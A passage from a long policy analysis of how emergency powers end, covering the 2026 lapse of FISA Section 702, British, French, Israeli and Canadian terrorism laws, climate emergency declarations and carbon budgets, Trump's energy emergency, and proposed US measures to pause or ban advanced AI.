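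Early in June, Congress had a good chance of reaching a compromise to renew Section 702 for three years. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had referred several of Trump's opponents to prosecutors over their mortgages, and Democrats who had always supported Section 702 refused to vote for it. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a long-term renewal, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected a short extension, 218 to 198. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and one of the law's firmest defenders, said that giving Pulte the power to search Americans' messages was like putting a machine gun "in the hand of a 5-year-old", according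 to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, although it was still in use and nobody in Congress had argued that terrorism was over. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it.

### Why the surveillance continued

The lapse has so far changed very little, because under the 2008 law any order in force when Section 702 expires continues until its own expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The secret court had approved another year of collection in March, three months before the lapse, so the Brennan Center calculates that the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027.

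Some members of Congress feared that companies would stop cooperating in the meantime. The law makes this unlikely because it preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits, and a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. The same court also ruled in 2008, after the earlier law lapsed, that it could still enforce the old orders. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, told McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible of Congress to accept any avoidable risk.

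This design weakens the deadline but makes it easier for members to use as leverage. They could let the law expire on 12 June without losing any intelligence for nine months, so they could hold out for changes or for a different director. Far fewer would have dared to vote no if the intelligence had stopped that day. The real deadline is March 2027. After that, the government would need an individual court order for most targets and would have to show probable cause that each is a foreign power or its agent, which it could not do for 350,000 people. Even then, the president might not accept the result. A week before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary".

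Since June the bargaining has come to involve other bills. Trump said he would oppose any extension unless Congress passed it together with an election bill, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026). In November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, the intelligence agencies' supporters began trying to add a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Himes's warning that "a very different 702" would emerge next year. Wyden, who opposes any renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to real reform, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Congress had not settled the matter by early December.

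### Britain's temporary act of 1974

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within eight days, with almost no dissent. The act let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers ban people from Great Britain, including British citizens from Northern Ireland. It would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it.

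The UK Parliament repeatedly renewed the Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974, and replaced it with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The 1984 version could last no more than five years, even with yearly renewals, after which the government would need a new bill. The 1989 version removed that limit but kept the yearly vote. The Labour opposition voted against renewal for more than a decade from 1983, but the Conservative government won every vote with its majority.

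Affirmative approval is a weaker check in parliamentary systems. In the United States, the president's opponents often control at least one chamber of Congress, and members of the president's own party can rebel without bringing the government down. In Britain, the government normally commands a majority in the House of Commons, so a yearly vote makes ministers defend a power in public but rarely threatens it.

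Northern Ireland had already lived under emergency powers almost continuously since its Special Powers Act of 1922, according to an article in Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East. European human rights law did little to stop this. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not hold suspects for more than four days without bringing them before a judge. In response, the government formally exempted itself from that rule, citing a public emergency.

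The main conflict ended with the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, but Parliament then made many of the temporary act's powers permanent in the Terrorism Act 2000. This suggests that emergency powers can stay in force for reasons other than a lasting danger. Jadaliyya stresses that the 2000 act came after the peace agreement and before September 11.

The government justified this by pointing to the Omagh bombing of August 1998, in which dissident republicans killed 29 people, and to threats it expected from other groups. The new act therefore defined terrorism broadly enough to cover any political, religious or ideological cause anywhere in the world. The law had dealt with one conflict that could end, but it now covered a permanent category of danger. American presidents have similarly merged emergencies about particular countries or groups into wider ones.

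The act also required a judge, rather than a minister, to approve detention beyond two days, and it left out the power to banish people from Great Britain, which the government had already let lapse. The special courts that tried terrorism cases in Northern Ireland without a jury lasted until 2007. Parliament then allowed non-jury trials there under a new rule that expires every two years, and has repeatedly extended it.

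A later British power did end at its deadline. In 2005 Tony Blair's government asked Parliament to let the police hold terrorism suspects for 90 days before charging them. The Commons refused by 322 votes to 291 and allowed 28 days, which both houses had to renew each year. In January 2011 a new coalition government let the 28-day limit lapse, and the maximum returned to 14 days, although the official terrorism threat level was "severe", meaning an attack was highly likely. But the police had not held anyone for longer than 14 days since 2007, and both coalition parties had promised to review the previous government's security laws.

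### France's two-year emergency

President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, while gunmen and bombers were killing 130 people in and around Paris. Under an act of 1955, only parliament could extend it beyond twelve days, and the National Assembly voted to do so by 551 to 6. The emergency allowed police to search homes without a judge's approval, and ministers to place people under house arrest and ban demonstrations. Parliament renewed it six times, as The Nation's *Even as ISIL Fades, States of Emergency Are Becoming Permanent* notes, and officials also used it against union and student protests. On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for six months instead. It ended on 1 November 2017, but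 only because parliament had passed a law in October that wrote milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. House searches, for example, now needed a judge's approval. Parliament set the new law's most disputed powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them once, and made them permanent in July 2021.

### Israel's emergency since 1948

Israel's first legislature declared a state of emergency on 19 May 1948, five days after independence and in the middle of a war. The declaration had no expiry date for almost half a century. A basic law that took effect in 1996 limits each declaration to a year, so the Knesset must vote to continue the emergency, and it has always done so.

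The Knesset would find it hard to stop, because so much other legislation depends on the declaration. This includes:

- a 1979 law that lets the defence minister detain people without trial for up to six months at a time, with no limit on renewals;
- a 1957 law that lets ministers control the supply of goods and services;
- a 1954 law against unauthorised entry into the country;
- a 1949 law on requisitioning land.

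If the declaration lapsed, all of these would lose force on the same day. A legislator who wants to keep administrative detention therefore has to vote for the controls on goods as well, even if she thinks they are absurd. Gross quotes a warning from the British judge Lord Devlin that a continuing emergency can become "a sort of statutory fiction" for prolonging laws that a government first passed for different reasons. That describes the Israeli arrangement well, although Israel's security problems are real.

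In 1999 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the Supreme Court to annul the country's declaration of a state of emergency. The case stayed open for thirteen years while the government reported on its efforts to rewrite the laws that depended on the declaration so that they would remain valid without it. The court dismissed the petition in May 2012. It accepted that Israel still faced serious threats and found that the government had made enough progress for the case to close, but urged it to finish the work. In 2016 the Knesset moved some counter-terrorism powers into a permanent law, but the emergency continued.

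Courts elsewhere have been similarly cautious. Sheeran (2013), in *Reconceptualizing States of Emergency under International Human Rights Law*, finds that international human rights bodies seldom reject a government's claim that an emergency exists, and prefer to ask whether particular measures go too far. He proposes formally leaving politicians to decide whether an emergency exists, so that judges no longer lend their authority to doubtful declarations. In Israel, courts would then review each law that depends on the state of emergency separately, which seems more promising than asking a court to declare the whole emergency over.

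### How often the deadline ended the power

After September 11, Canada's parliament allowed judges to compel witnesses to testify in terrorism investigations and police to arrest people briefly to prevent an attack. Both powers had a five-year limit. In February 2007, the House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending them. The government had a minority of the seats, and the police had never made a preventive arrest under the law.

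| Power | How the legislature set the limit | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen sections of the Patriot Act | Expiry in 2005 | Permanent since 2006 |
| Business records, roving wiretaps and lone wolf surveillance | Expiry in 2005 or soon after | Extended many times, narrowed in 2015, expired in 2020 |
| Section 702 | Expiry in 2012 | Renewed three times, expired in June 2026, still in use under an existing court order |
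| Britain's 1974 act | Renewal after six months, later yearly | Mostly permanent since the Terrorism Act 2000 |
| Britain's 28-day detention | Yearly renewal | Lapsed in 2011 |
| Canada's hearings and preventive arrest | Expiry in 2007 | Lapsed in 2007, restored in 2013 |
| France's state of emergency | Renewal after twelve days, then every few months | Ended in 2017, with milder versions of some powers now permanent |
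| Israel's state of emergency | Yearly renewal since 1996 | Still in force |

These eight powers, or groups of powers, are prominent cases rather than a representative sample, so the proportions mean little, but they show that such powers can lapse. Four expired because a legislature or government did not renew them, though Canada later restored its own and the fate of Section 702 is still open. In three others, much of the power became permanent. Usually the powers were renewed several times first, and often narrowed somewhat along the way.

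Legislators let these four powers lapse because they distrusted the people who would use them, because a new government wanted to undo its predecessor's laws, or because hardly anyone was using them, not because anyone found that the danger had passed. The official threat level in Britain was severe, and some American legislators who voted against Section 702 thought it saved lives. But the peace in Northern Ireland, the clearest case of a danger receding, led to a permanent law.

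### Formality or bargaining

Gross argues that renewal requirements slow the normalisation of emergency powers but do not stop it, and he can cite the British and Israeli votes as evidence. He attributes this partly to fear. People judge how likely an attack is by how easily they can picture one, and they tend to focus on the worst outcome and ignore how improbable it is. A legislature that votes soon after an attack will therefore probably overrate the danger. The French parliament's reversal after Nice is a good example, although that attack was also evidence that the threat remained.

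The Westminster Foundation for Democracy and Molloy cautiously hold the opposing view, that a deadline is valuable because of the review it forces. The American record gives this some support. Deadlines brought about the hearings of 2005, the end of bulk collection in 2015 and the search rules of 2024. McDaniel writes that a bipartisan group of members of Congress has pushed for privacy reforms every time Section 702 has come up for renewal.

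Deadlines, though, have a poor record of forcing disclosure. Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, but the public learned about bulk collection only from a later leak. In April 2026 Cotton and Mark Warner, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the administration to publish the secret court's latest order on Section 702 within 15 days, so that members could read it before they voted. The administration had not published it by early December. It loses little by withholding such a document if it expects Congress to renew the law anyway, or if the surveillance will continue for months after a lapse.

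Deadlines have worked better as leverage, but not always for a relevant purpose. In 2026 members and the president used the renewal of a surveillance law to fight over a digital currency, an election bill and the choice of an intelligence director. Of these, the choice of director was reasonable to consider, because the danger of a power depends heavily on who holds it. A legislature may never be able to certify that an open-ended threat is over, but it can decide whether it still trusts the government with the power, and several of these votes depended on that trust.

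## The climate emergency

People use "climate emergency" for a symbolic declaration by a parliament or city council, for a proposal that a US president use emergency statutes against fossil fuels, and for a philosophical argument that the danger could justify exceptional authority. Only the American proposal involves a declared emergency in the legal sense. Unlike terrorism, climate change is something scientists can measure, so a government could in principle set a measured level at which an emergency power would end.

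### Declarations that give nobody any power

Darebin, a suburban council in Melbourne, declared the first climate emergency in December 2016. According to Climate Emergency Declaration, a campaign website, 2,366 jurisdictions in 40 countries have now declared one, including 18 national governments. These jurisdictions cover more than a billion people. Most of the national declarations came in 2019 and 2020.

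*The Public Law Paradoxes of Climate Emergency Declarations* (Stacey, 2022) examines declarations made in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Most are statements by legislatures, whereas a legal state of emergency is usually an order that the executive makes under an emergency statute. The climate declarations do not authorise typical emergency measures such as evacuating people or taking property. The motion that the British House of Commons passed on 1 May 2019 did not bind the government to do anything.

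The declarations therefore give no power that has to lapse, but Stacey still finds the problem of the missing end point in them, because they treat the emergency as both temporary and permanent. Politicians spoke of having twelve years left, but the measures they had in mind, such as building codes and carbon prices, had no clear end. A member of the legislature in Yukon, in northern Canada, called it an "ever-evolving emergency". Someone researchers interviewed about New Zealand's declarations made the same point in the NZ Herald, saying that climate change is unlike a fire, where "once the fire is out the emergency is over".

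The declarations mostly changed planning. In *Beyond the words*, the campaign group Climate Emergency Declaration summarises a 2025 study of 39 councils in the Australian state of Victoria, of which 34 wrote a dedicated climate plan after declaring an emergency. The group admits that nobody has yet shown whether emissions fell as a result. In Britain the Environmental Law Foundation, a charity, reviewed 376 local authorities and found that about 79 percent had declared an emergency, many with a target of net zero by 2030. It concluded that councils needed to give the target far more weight in their decisions, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric*. Interviews in London for *What next for local government climate emergency declarations?* suggest that councils used the declarations to state their intentions, make a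 political gesture and prompt local action.

A council can end such an emergency as easily as it declared it, even if the climate has not improved. In July 2025 Durham County Council in northern England voted to rescind its declaration, shortly after the right-wing party Reform UK won a majority there.

### How long the carbon budget will last

Warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people have ever emitted, much more than on what they emit in any one year. The relationship is close to a straight line, in which every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. This lets scientists calculate a remaining carbon budget, the amount that people can still emit before warming reaches a chosen limit:

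budget in billions of tonnes = (limit − warming so far − warming expected from other causes) ÷ 0.00045

The newest figures come from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), published on 10 November. The remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels is 150 billion tonnes of CO2. The project expects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use. If emissions stay at that level from the start of 2027, the budget will run out in about three and a half years, around the middle of 2030.

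That date is less certain than it looks. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) uses a different assessment, which puts the remaining budget at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. For an 83 percent chance, the budget is 30 billion tonnes, which the world used up within the year. The 130 billion estimate was the same as the year before, even though people had since emitted about 42 billion tonnes, because a new assessment found that human-caused warming had risen less than scientists expected.

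Carbon budgets would work fairly well as a measured end condition because researchers at dozens of institutions in many countries calculate them, and no single government controls the results. A government would still have to choose a temperature limit and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, and these choices affect the budget much more than scientific revisions do. The Global Carbon Project put the budget for 2°C at 1,055 billion tonnes as of January 2026, enough for about 25 years. Depending on the government's choices, the budget runs out this year or around 2050.

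A measured threshold can also give a false signal. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, but Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes this largely to the war with Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut oil use. The projection ranges from a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent. Total emissions, including land use, are heading for a record high. A climate power that lapsed by law once fossil emissions started to fall could therefore have ended because of a war.

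### What "over" would mean

The answer depends on which part of the problem a government measures.

| What it measures | When the emergency would be over | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | When they reach net zero, meaning that people remove as much CO2 as they emit | Total emissions are at a record high |
| Temperature | When warming falls back below the chosen limit | Somebody would have to remove about 220 billion tonnes of CO2 for every 0.1°C |
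| Damage | When losses stop growing, or people have made them good | Seas will rise for centuries, and extinct species do not come back |

At net zero, the global temperature roughly stops rising. The oceans keep warming in response to past emissions, but they and the land also keep absorbing CO2, and these two effects approximately cancel. The temperature does not fall, however. If the world reached net zero at 1.8°C of warming, the heatwaves that come with that warming would continue for centuries unless people removed CO2 from the air on an enormous scale.

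New methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air, which exclude planting trees, offset less than 30 minutes' worth of a year's fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project. Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026) reports that a temporary breach of the 1.5°C limit is now "inevitable", yet plans to return to that limit depend on removal.

The claim that some dangers have no recognisable end point is therefore true of climate damage but not of emissions. A power to close coal plants or ration petrol exists to cut emissions, so a legislature could make it lapse at net zero, even though the seas would still be rising. So an emergency power can end once it has served its purpose, even if the wider danger remains. But many governments aim to reach net zero around 2050, and a power that lasts for a quarter of a century is only technically temporary.

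### Deadlines and the harm they may do

The geographer Mike Hulme accepts that climate change is serious but thinks treating it as an emergency is harmful. His 2019 essay *Climate Emergency Politics Is Dangerous* argues that emergency thinking reduces politics to a single urgent goal. Climate change is connected to poverty, the loss of species and much else, and Hulme, as quoted by Stacey, holds that such problems call for "plural goals and political creativity". For example, a government concerned only with carbon emissions may put a wind farm on indigenous land without asking. Stacey adds that some indigenous scholars share this worry.

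Hulme and several colleagues made a related argument about deadlines the same year. A 2018 UN scientific report had found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require roughly halving emissions by 2030, and campaigners turned this into the claim that the world had twelve years left. But nothing in the climate changes abruptly in 2030. People may stop believing the warnings if the date passes and life goes on. Those who do believe them may give up, or accept drastic measures such as artificially dimming sunlight.

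The carbon budget supports Hulme on this point. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.45°C of warming, so the last 150 billion tonnes before the limit add roughly 0.07°C, as do the first 150 billion tonnes after it. The climate system does have thresholds, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, but nobody knows exactly where they are, and they do not coincide with round numbers. An arbitrary date can still be useful, because parliaments work to deadlines, and courts and voters cannot check whether a target of "as soon as possible" has been met.

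### What a US president could have done

American campaigners wanted a declaration with legal force. During Joe Biden's presidency, environmental groups and some Democrats in Congress urged him to declare a national emergency over climate change, which would have opened up several powers:

- **Oil exports.** Congress lifted a ban on exporting crude oil in December 2015. The same law lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict exports again, for up to a year at a time.
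- **Offshore drilling.** Leases in federal waters include a clause that allows the government to suspend operations during a national emergency, if the defence secretary recommends it.
- **Foreign trade and investment.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act could have let him block some dealings in fossil fuels abroad.

Biden never declared a climate emergency. In June 2022 he used the Defense Production Act, which did not require an emergency declaration, to support American production of heat pumps and parts for solar panels. On the same day he declared a much narrower emergency, over electricity supply, to waive certain import duties on solar panels for two years. The waiver ended on schedule in June 2024, and a trade court later ruled it unlawful.

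Elizabeth Goitein, who studies emergency powers at the Brennan Center, agrees that climate change is a grave danger but opposes using these powers against it. She argues that Congress wrote them for sudden crises that leave it no time to act, not for long-standing problems, however serious. They are also not meant for bypassing Congress after it has rejected a policy. Donald Trump did this in 2019 to pay for a border wall, and a second president doing so for a better cause would help make it normal.

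Her argument is also partly about effectiveness. The statutes let a president stop certain things, such as exports, far more easily than they let him build a new electricity grid. His measures would last only as long as he or a like-minded successor kept renewing the emergency, and investors in a power plant want to know what the rules will be for thirty years. Supporters of a declaration could reply that Congress had failed to act since the 1980s and that even a few years of lower emissions reduce warming permanently. The case for bypassing Congress weakened in August 2022, when Congress passed the largest climate law in American history. It became stronger again in 2025, when a later Congress repealed much of that law.

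### Whether the danger could justify authoritarian measures

The political theorist Ross Mittiga goes further than the campaigners. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, divides political legitimacy into two layers. Foundational legitimacy is a government's ability to keep its people safe, which includes keeping them supplied with food, water and shelter. Contingent legitimacy is the use of power in ways that people can accept, which today usually means through democracy and individual rights. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

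1. A government that cannot keep people safe is not legitimate, however democratic it is.
2. In normal times safety and democracy are compatible, but in an emergency they can conflict.
3. When they conflict, safety comes first, because democracy and rights cannot survive for long without it.
4. Climate change threatens safety on a scale that could produce this conflict.
5. So authoritarian measures against it could be legitimate, if nothing else would work.

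Mittiga's examples include restrictions on eating meat, censorship of climate denial, a ban on candidates with close ties to polluting industries, and institutions that could overturn a referendum against a carbon tax. He presents these measures as a warning, and argues that people who dislike the prospect should support strong action now, before the choice arises.

He also says the measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the crisis requires. He notes with approval that most countries demand a transparent standard for deciding when a threat has arisen and passed, which may stop governments from declaring emergencies against "amorphous entities, like terrorism". But it is hard to see how climate change would meet that standard unless a government measured the threat by emissions. Mittiga expects the disruption to last so long that it may permanently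 change what people accept as legitimate.

Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace replied in the *Journal of Democracy* that emergency powers are only for situations that are urgent, dangerous, sudden and temporary. They accept that climate change is urgent and dangerous, but argue that it has been building for decades and will not pass, so "there is time to make laws". Mittiga (2025) responded in the same journal, in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, with the example of a hypothetical asteroid that would probably hit the Earth late this century. Governments could deflect it only by starting at once and working for decades. The threat would be neither sudden nor temporary, but Mittiga thinks it should count as an emergency that could justify special legal measures.

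The asteroid example is a good argument against making suddenness part of the definition of an emergency, but a weaker argument for emergency powers, because a legislature with decades to prepare could pass an asteroid law. The two sides mainly disagree about whether an option counts as available when a legislature could take it but will not. If it does, emergency powers are almost never necessary against a slow danger. If it does not, an executive may override any legislature that disagrees with it about something important enough, and every executive thinks its own priorities are important.

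Mittiga can fairly say that democracies have not done nearly enough. Annual global emissions have grown by more than half since 1992, when countries first agreed to limit them. But he concedes that authoritarian governments have not done better, and that there is little good evidence about which kind of government performs best. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) doubts that the type of government is the main obstacle, because fossil fuel interests can capture policy in democracies and autocracies alike. A reply to Mittiga in ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* blames the failure on too little democracy in Western states. By 2025 Mittiga himself had moved in this direction, and put most of his hope in protest movements and in citizens' assemblies with real authority, ideally with members chosen by lot.

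His case for authoritarian measures therefore fails his own test for now. Nobody has shown that they would have a reasonable chance of success.

### Emergency measures that are meant to last

Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, law professors at Berkeley, make a more limited case for using emergency powers beyond national security. Their article *Emergency Powers for Good* begins by noting that governments already use emergencies to push through lasting reforms. The European Union did so during the pandemic, when it borrowed jointly on a large scale for the first time and spent much of the money on climate projects. Chachko and Linos want courts to accept such measures only if the measures have broad cross-party support and do not burden vulnerable groups, even indirectly.

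Schmidt and Kimbrell criticise this from the right in *Unlawful Actions for Good*. They work for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group that campaigns to restrict emergency powers. They point out that emergency measures usually end when the emergency does, but a measure that transforms society is by definition not temporary. They also distrust consensus as a test, because people in a crisis rally round the government and critics fall silent, and the measure remains after that mood has passed.

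Schmidt and Kimbrell's best evidence is an example from the original article. In 2008 George W. Bush rescued the American car industry with money that Congress had set aside for banks. Chachko and Linos count this as consensus because Bush, Barack Obama and the Democratic leaders of Congress all supported it. But many Republicans opposed it, and the Senate had already blocked a separate bill to rescue the carmakers. Schmidt and Kimbrell argue that if this counts as broad agreement, judges can stretch the standard to fit whatever they favour.

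In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos answer that their test is strict enough that both Biden's cancellation of student debt and Trump's border wall fail it. They would also keep the usual time limits, so that agreement driven by fear does not become entrenched.

A time limit only partly answers the objection, because it can end the government's authority to take new measures but does not undo those already taken. The EU's authority to borrow for its pandemic fund had an expiry date, for example, but the repayments run until 2058. This may be acceptable, and in climate policy lasting effects might even be the aim, since a wind farm that a government approves under a two-year power produces electricity for decades. But the public should then judge the measure as permanent. A US climate emergency also seems unlikely to pass the consensus test, because the two parties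 disagree about almost every part of climate policy.

### The energy emergency of 2025

*One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) describes the national energy emergency that Trump declared on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump cited high prices and inadequate supply, and told agencies to use any lawful emergency authority to produce more energy. The declaration covered oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower and geothermal energy but left out wind, solar and batteries, which are among the quickest sources to build. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against ending the emergency, and Trump renewed it in January 2026.

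The Interior Department used the declaration to speed up environmental reviews. Reviews that normally take up to a year now take about 14 days, and reviews of projects with significant effects take about 28 days instead of two years. The department has used the faster process for mines that will operate long after any emergency is over. It approved the reopening of a uranium mine in Utah 11 days after announcing the review, with no public comment and one week for local tribes to respond. In Wyoming, it took 28 days to review an expansion that will let a coal mine extract another 9 million tons of federal coal.

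The Energy Department has kept old power plants open. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets it order a plant to run during an emergency, in these cases for up to 90 days at a time. Between 2020 and 2024 it issued eight such orders, all in response to extreme weather and each lasting between one and four days. In May 2025 it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was about to close, to keep running through a summer of high demand. It renewed the order in August and again in November. It cited the growth of data centres for artificial intelligence, among other reasons, and said the emergency conditions were "also likely to continue in subsequent years". By the end of the year it had given similar orders to an oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania and to four more coal plants. The first 90 days at Campbell cost a net $53 million.

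These orders have a fixed end date, which is usually the firmest kind of end condition. But the department can issue a new order just before the old one expires, and it defines the emergency as a trend in demand that may last for years. The orders also do not depend legally on Trump's declaration, so the department could go on issuing them even if Congress ended the national emergency.

The challengers had made little progress in court by January 2026. The department had rejected every request to reconsider its orders. Environmental groups, consumer advocates and several states had then sued in federal court, but the two sides had not finished submitting their arguments in any of these cases. Federal energy regulators had also refused to spare consumers the costs of the Campbell and Pennsylvania plants. Fifteen states had sued separately in May 2025 over the declaration and the fast permits.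 Kranz considers the government's legal position shaky, mainly because the individual statutes require a real emergency even though the National Emergencies Act does not define one.

Goitein's warning looks stronger after this. Biden did not set the precedent she feared, so climate campaigners are not to blame for the energy emergency. But the episode shows that the powers they wanted work equally well for fossil fuels. A future president could use the same fast reviews for wind farms, and the next could switch back to coal.

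### Britain's permanent law

Britain took a different route with the Climate Change Act 2008, which the House of Commons passed by 463 votes to 3. It is ordinary law with no expiry date, and it works like this:

1. The act sets a long-term target. This was originally a cut of 80 percent from 1990 levels by 2050, and since 2019 it has been net zero.
2. Ministers set a legal limit on emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years in advance, and Parliament has to approve it.
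3. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the limits and reports to Parliament every year on progress.
4. Ministers must publish plans for meeting the limits and answer the committee's reports.

The House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, and the Committee on Climate Change recommended the net zero target the next day. Parliament approved the target in June, using a procedure already in the Climate Change Act 2008. The declaration may have added political pressure, but the government needed no emergency power.

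The act avoids the exit problem because it gives ministers duties and very little extra power. Normal government continues under it, so nobody has to certify that the climate is safe to end an emergency. Courts can also enforce it. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans were too vague to satisfy the act, and ministers had to rewrite them. Britain has met its first three five-year limits, and its emissions are now about half their 1990 level. The act does not account for all of this progress, since the decline of coal and heavy industry began earlier and the financial crisis of 2008 helped Britain meet the first limit.

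Mittiga could object that this is still too slow, and the figures for limiting warming to 1.5°C would support him. But almost no country is moving fast enough, with or without emergency powers, and few large economies have cut their emissions as far as Britain has.

The agreement of 2008 has since broken down. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the Conservative Party, promised to repeal the act if her party won the next election. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who had introduced the net zero target, called this a catastrophic mistake. Reform UK also wants to abandon net zero, while the Labour government elected in 2024 supports the act. A change of government could therefore undo permanent law too, but the act's opponents would have to win an election and pass a repeal through both houses of Parliament. Trump, by contrast, created the energy emergency with a signature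 on his first day, and a successor could end it the same way.

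## Proposed emergency measures on AI and when each would end

No US president has declared a national emergency over AI. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called it one in a Senate floor speech on 2 December 2026, but only a president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the speech changed no law and no vote followed it.

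Sanders said that AI "demands immediate and bold action from Congress", and he plans to reintroduce a bill next year that would pause advanced AI development, according to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*. He was not asking Donald Trump to use emergency powers. Most other proposals for drastic limits on AI are also ordinary bills, treaties or voluntary halts. But supporters present many of them as exceptional and temporary, so they need an end condition as much as emergency powers do.

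### The cyber emergency and AI

One emergency already in force has supported rules on AI. In April 2015, Barack Obama declared a national emergency over cyber attacks from abroad, in Executive Order 13694, so the government could freeze foreign hackers' assets. On his last full day in office in January 2021, Donald Trump used the same emergency to order rules that would make American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers.

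Joe Biden then extended it to AI. In an October 2023 executive order, he told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large AI models that could help with cyber attacks. This part of the order relied on the 2015 emergency. A better-known part, which required American developers to report on their most powerful models, relied on the Defense Production Act and needed no declared emergency.

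The department proposed the cloud rules in January 2024, but they had not taken effect when Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office. The emergency continued, and in March 2026 Trump extended it beyond 1 April 2026. His message to Congress, *Report of the Continuation of the National Emergency* (Trump, 2026), listed Biden's AI order among the steps taken under the emergency and noted that he had revoked the order.

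The AI rules ended because a new president did not want them. The next president could still use the emergency they rested on to order similar rules without a new declaration, but could not go much further, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a new declaration for a new threat and covers only threats that come wholly or largely from abroad. The Act is much better suited to dealing with a foreign hacker who rents American computers than with an American company that loses control of its own model.

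### A pause until an agency is ready

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, wrote the bill that Sanders wants to bring back, and they announced it on 3 September 2026. The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the pause would stop advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was "up and running" and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

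Under the ban, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, and the agency would supervise the destruction of any that existed. A person who broke either rule could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company.

The pause would end when the government finished building an institution. This condition is unusually practical because people could see whether it had been met, and nobody would have to find that AI had become safe. The power to halt development would then give way to permanent regulation, much as France's state of emergency did in 2017.

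This also makes the pause easy to shorten or prolong. The sponsors' summary sets no deadline for the agency. A president could end the pause early by staffing the agency quickly and having it issue weak rules, or extend it for years by leaving the rules unfinished. Either way, the president could claim to be following the law, because whether rules are "clear" is a matter of opinion.

The ban has no end condition, and its sponsors are open about this. They compare the penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which are also permanent. This is roughly what Greene recommends for dangers that do not pass. The difficulty is the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system capable of planning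 and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Many people would say that the best models on sale today already meet the first test. If a court agreed, a ban meant for future technology would apply to those models at once, and the temporary pause would matter much less than the permanent ban.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and has not advanced since. It will have a better chance of a vote once Democrats control both chambers in January, though the president could still veto it.

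### A moratorium that only a new law can lift

Sanders had proposed a different halt six months earlier, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. Their bill would stop the expansion of AI data centres, the large buildings full of specialised chips in which companies train and run AI models. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the sponsors say that the moratorium would last until strong national safeguards ensure three things:

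- AI is safe and effective.
- Its economic gains benefit workers as well as the owners of technology companies.
- It does not raise electricity prices, harm communities or damage the environment.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards.

These aims go far beyond preventing a catastrophe, and some would be very hard to verify. A regulator can check electricity bills, but economists could argue for decades about whether workers had received a fair share of the gains from AI. The legal end condition is simpler, because the moratorium would continue until Congress passed a law expressly lifting it.

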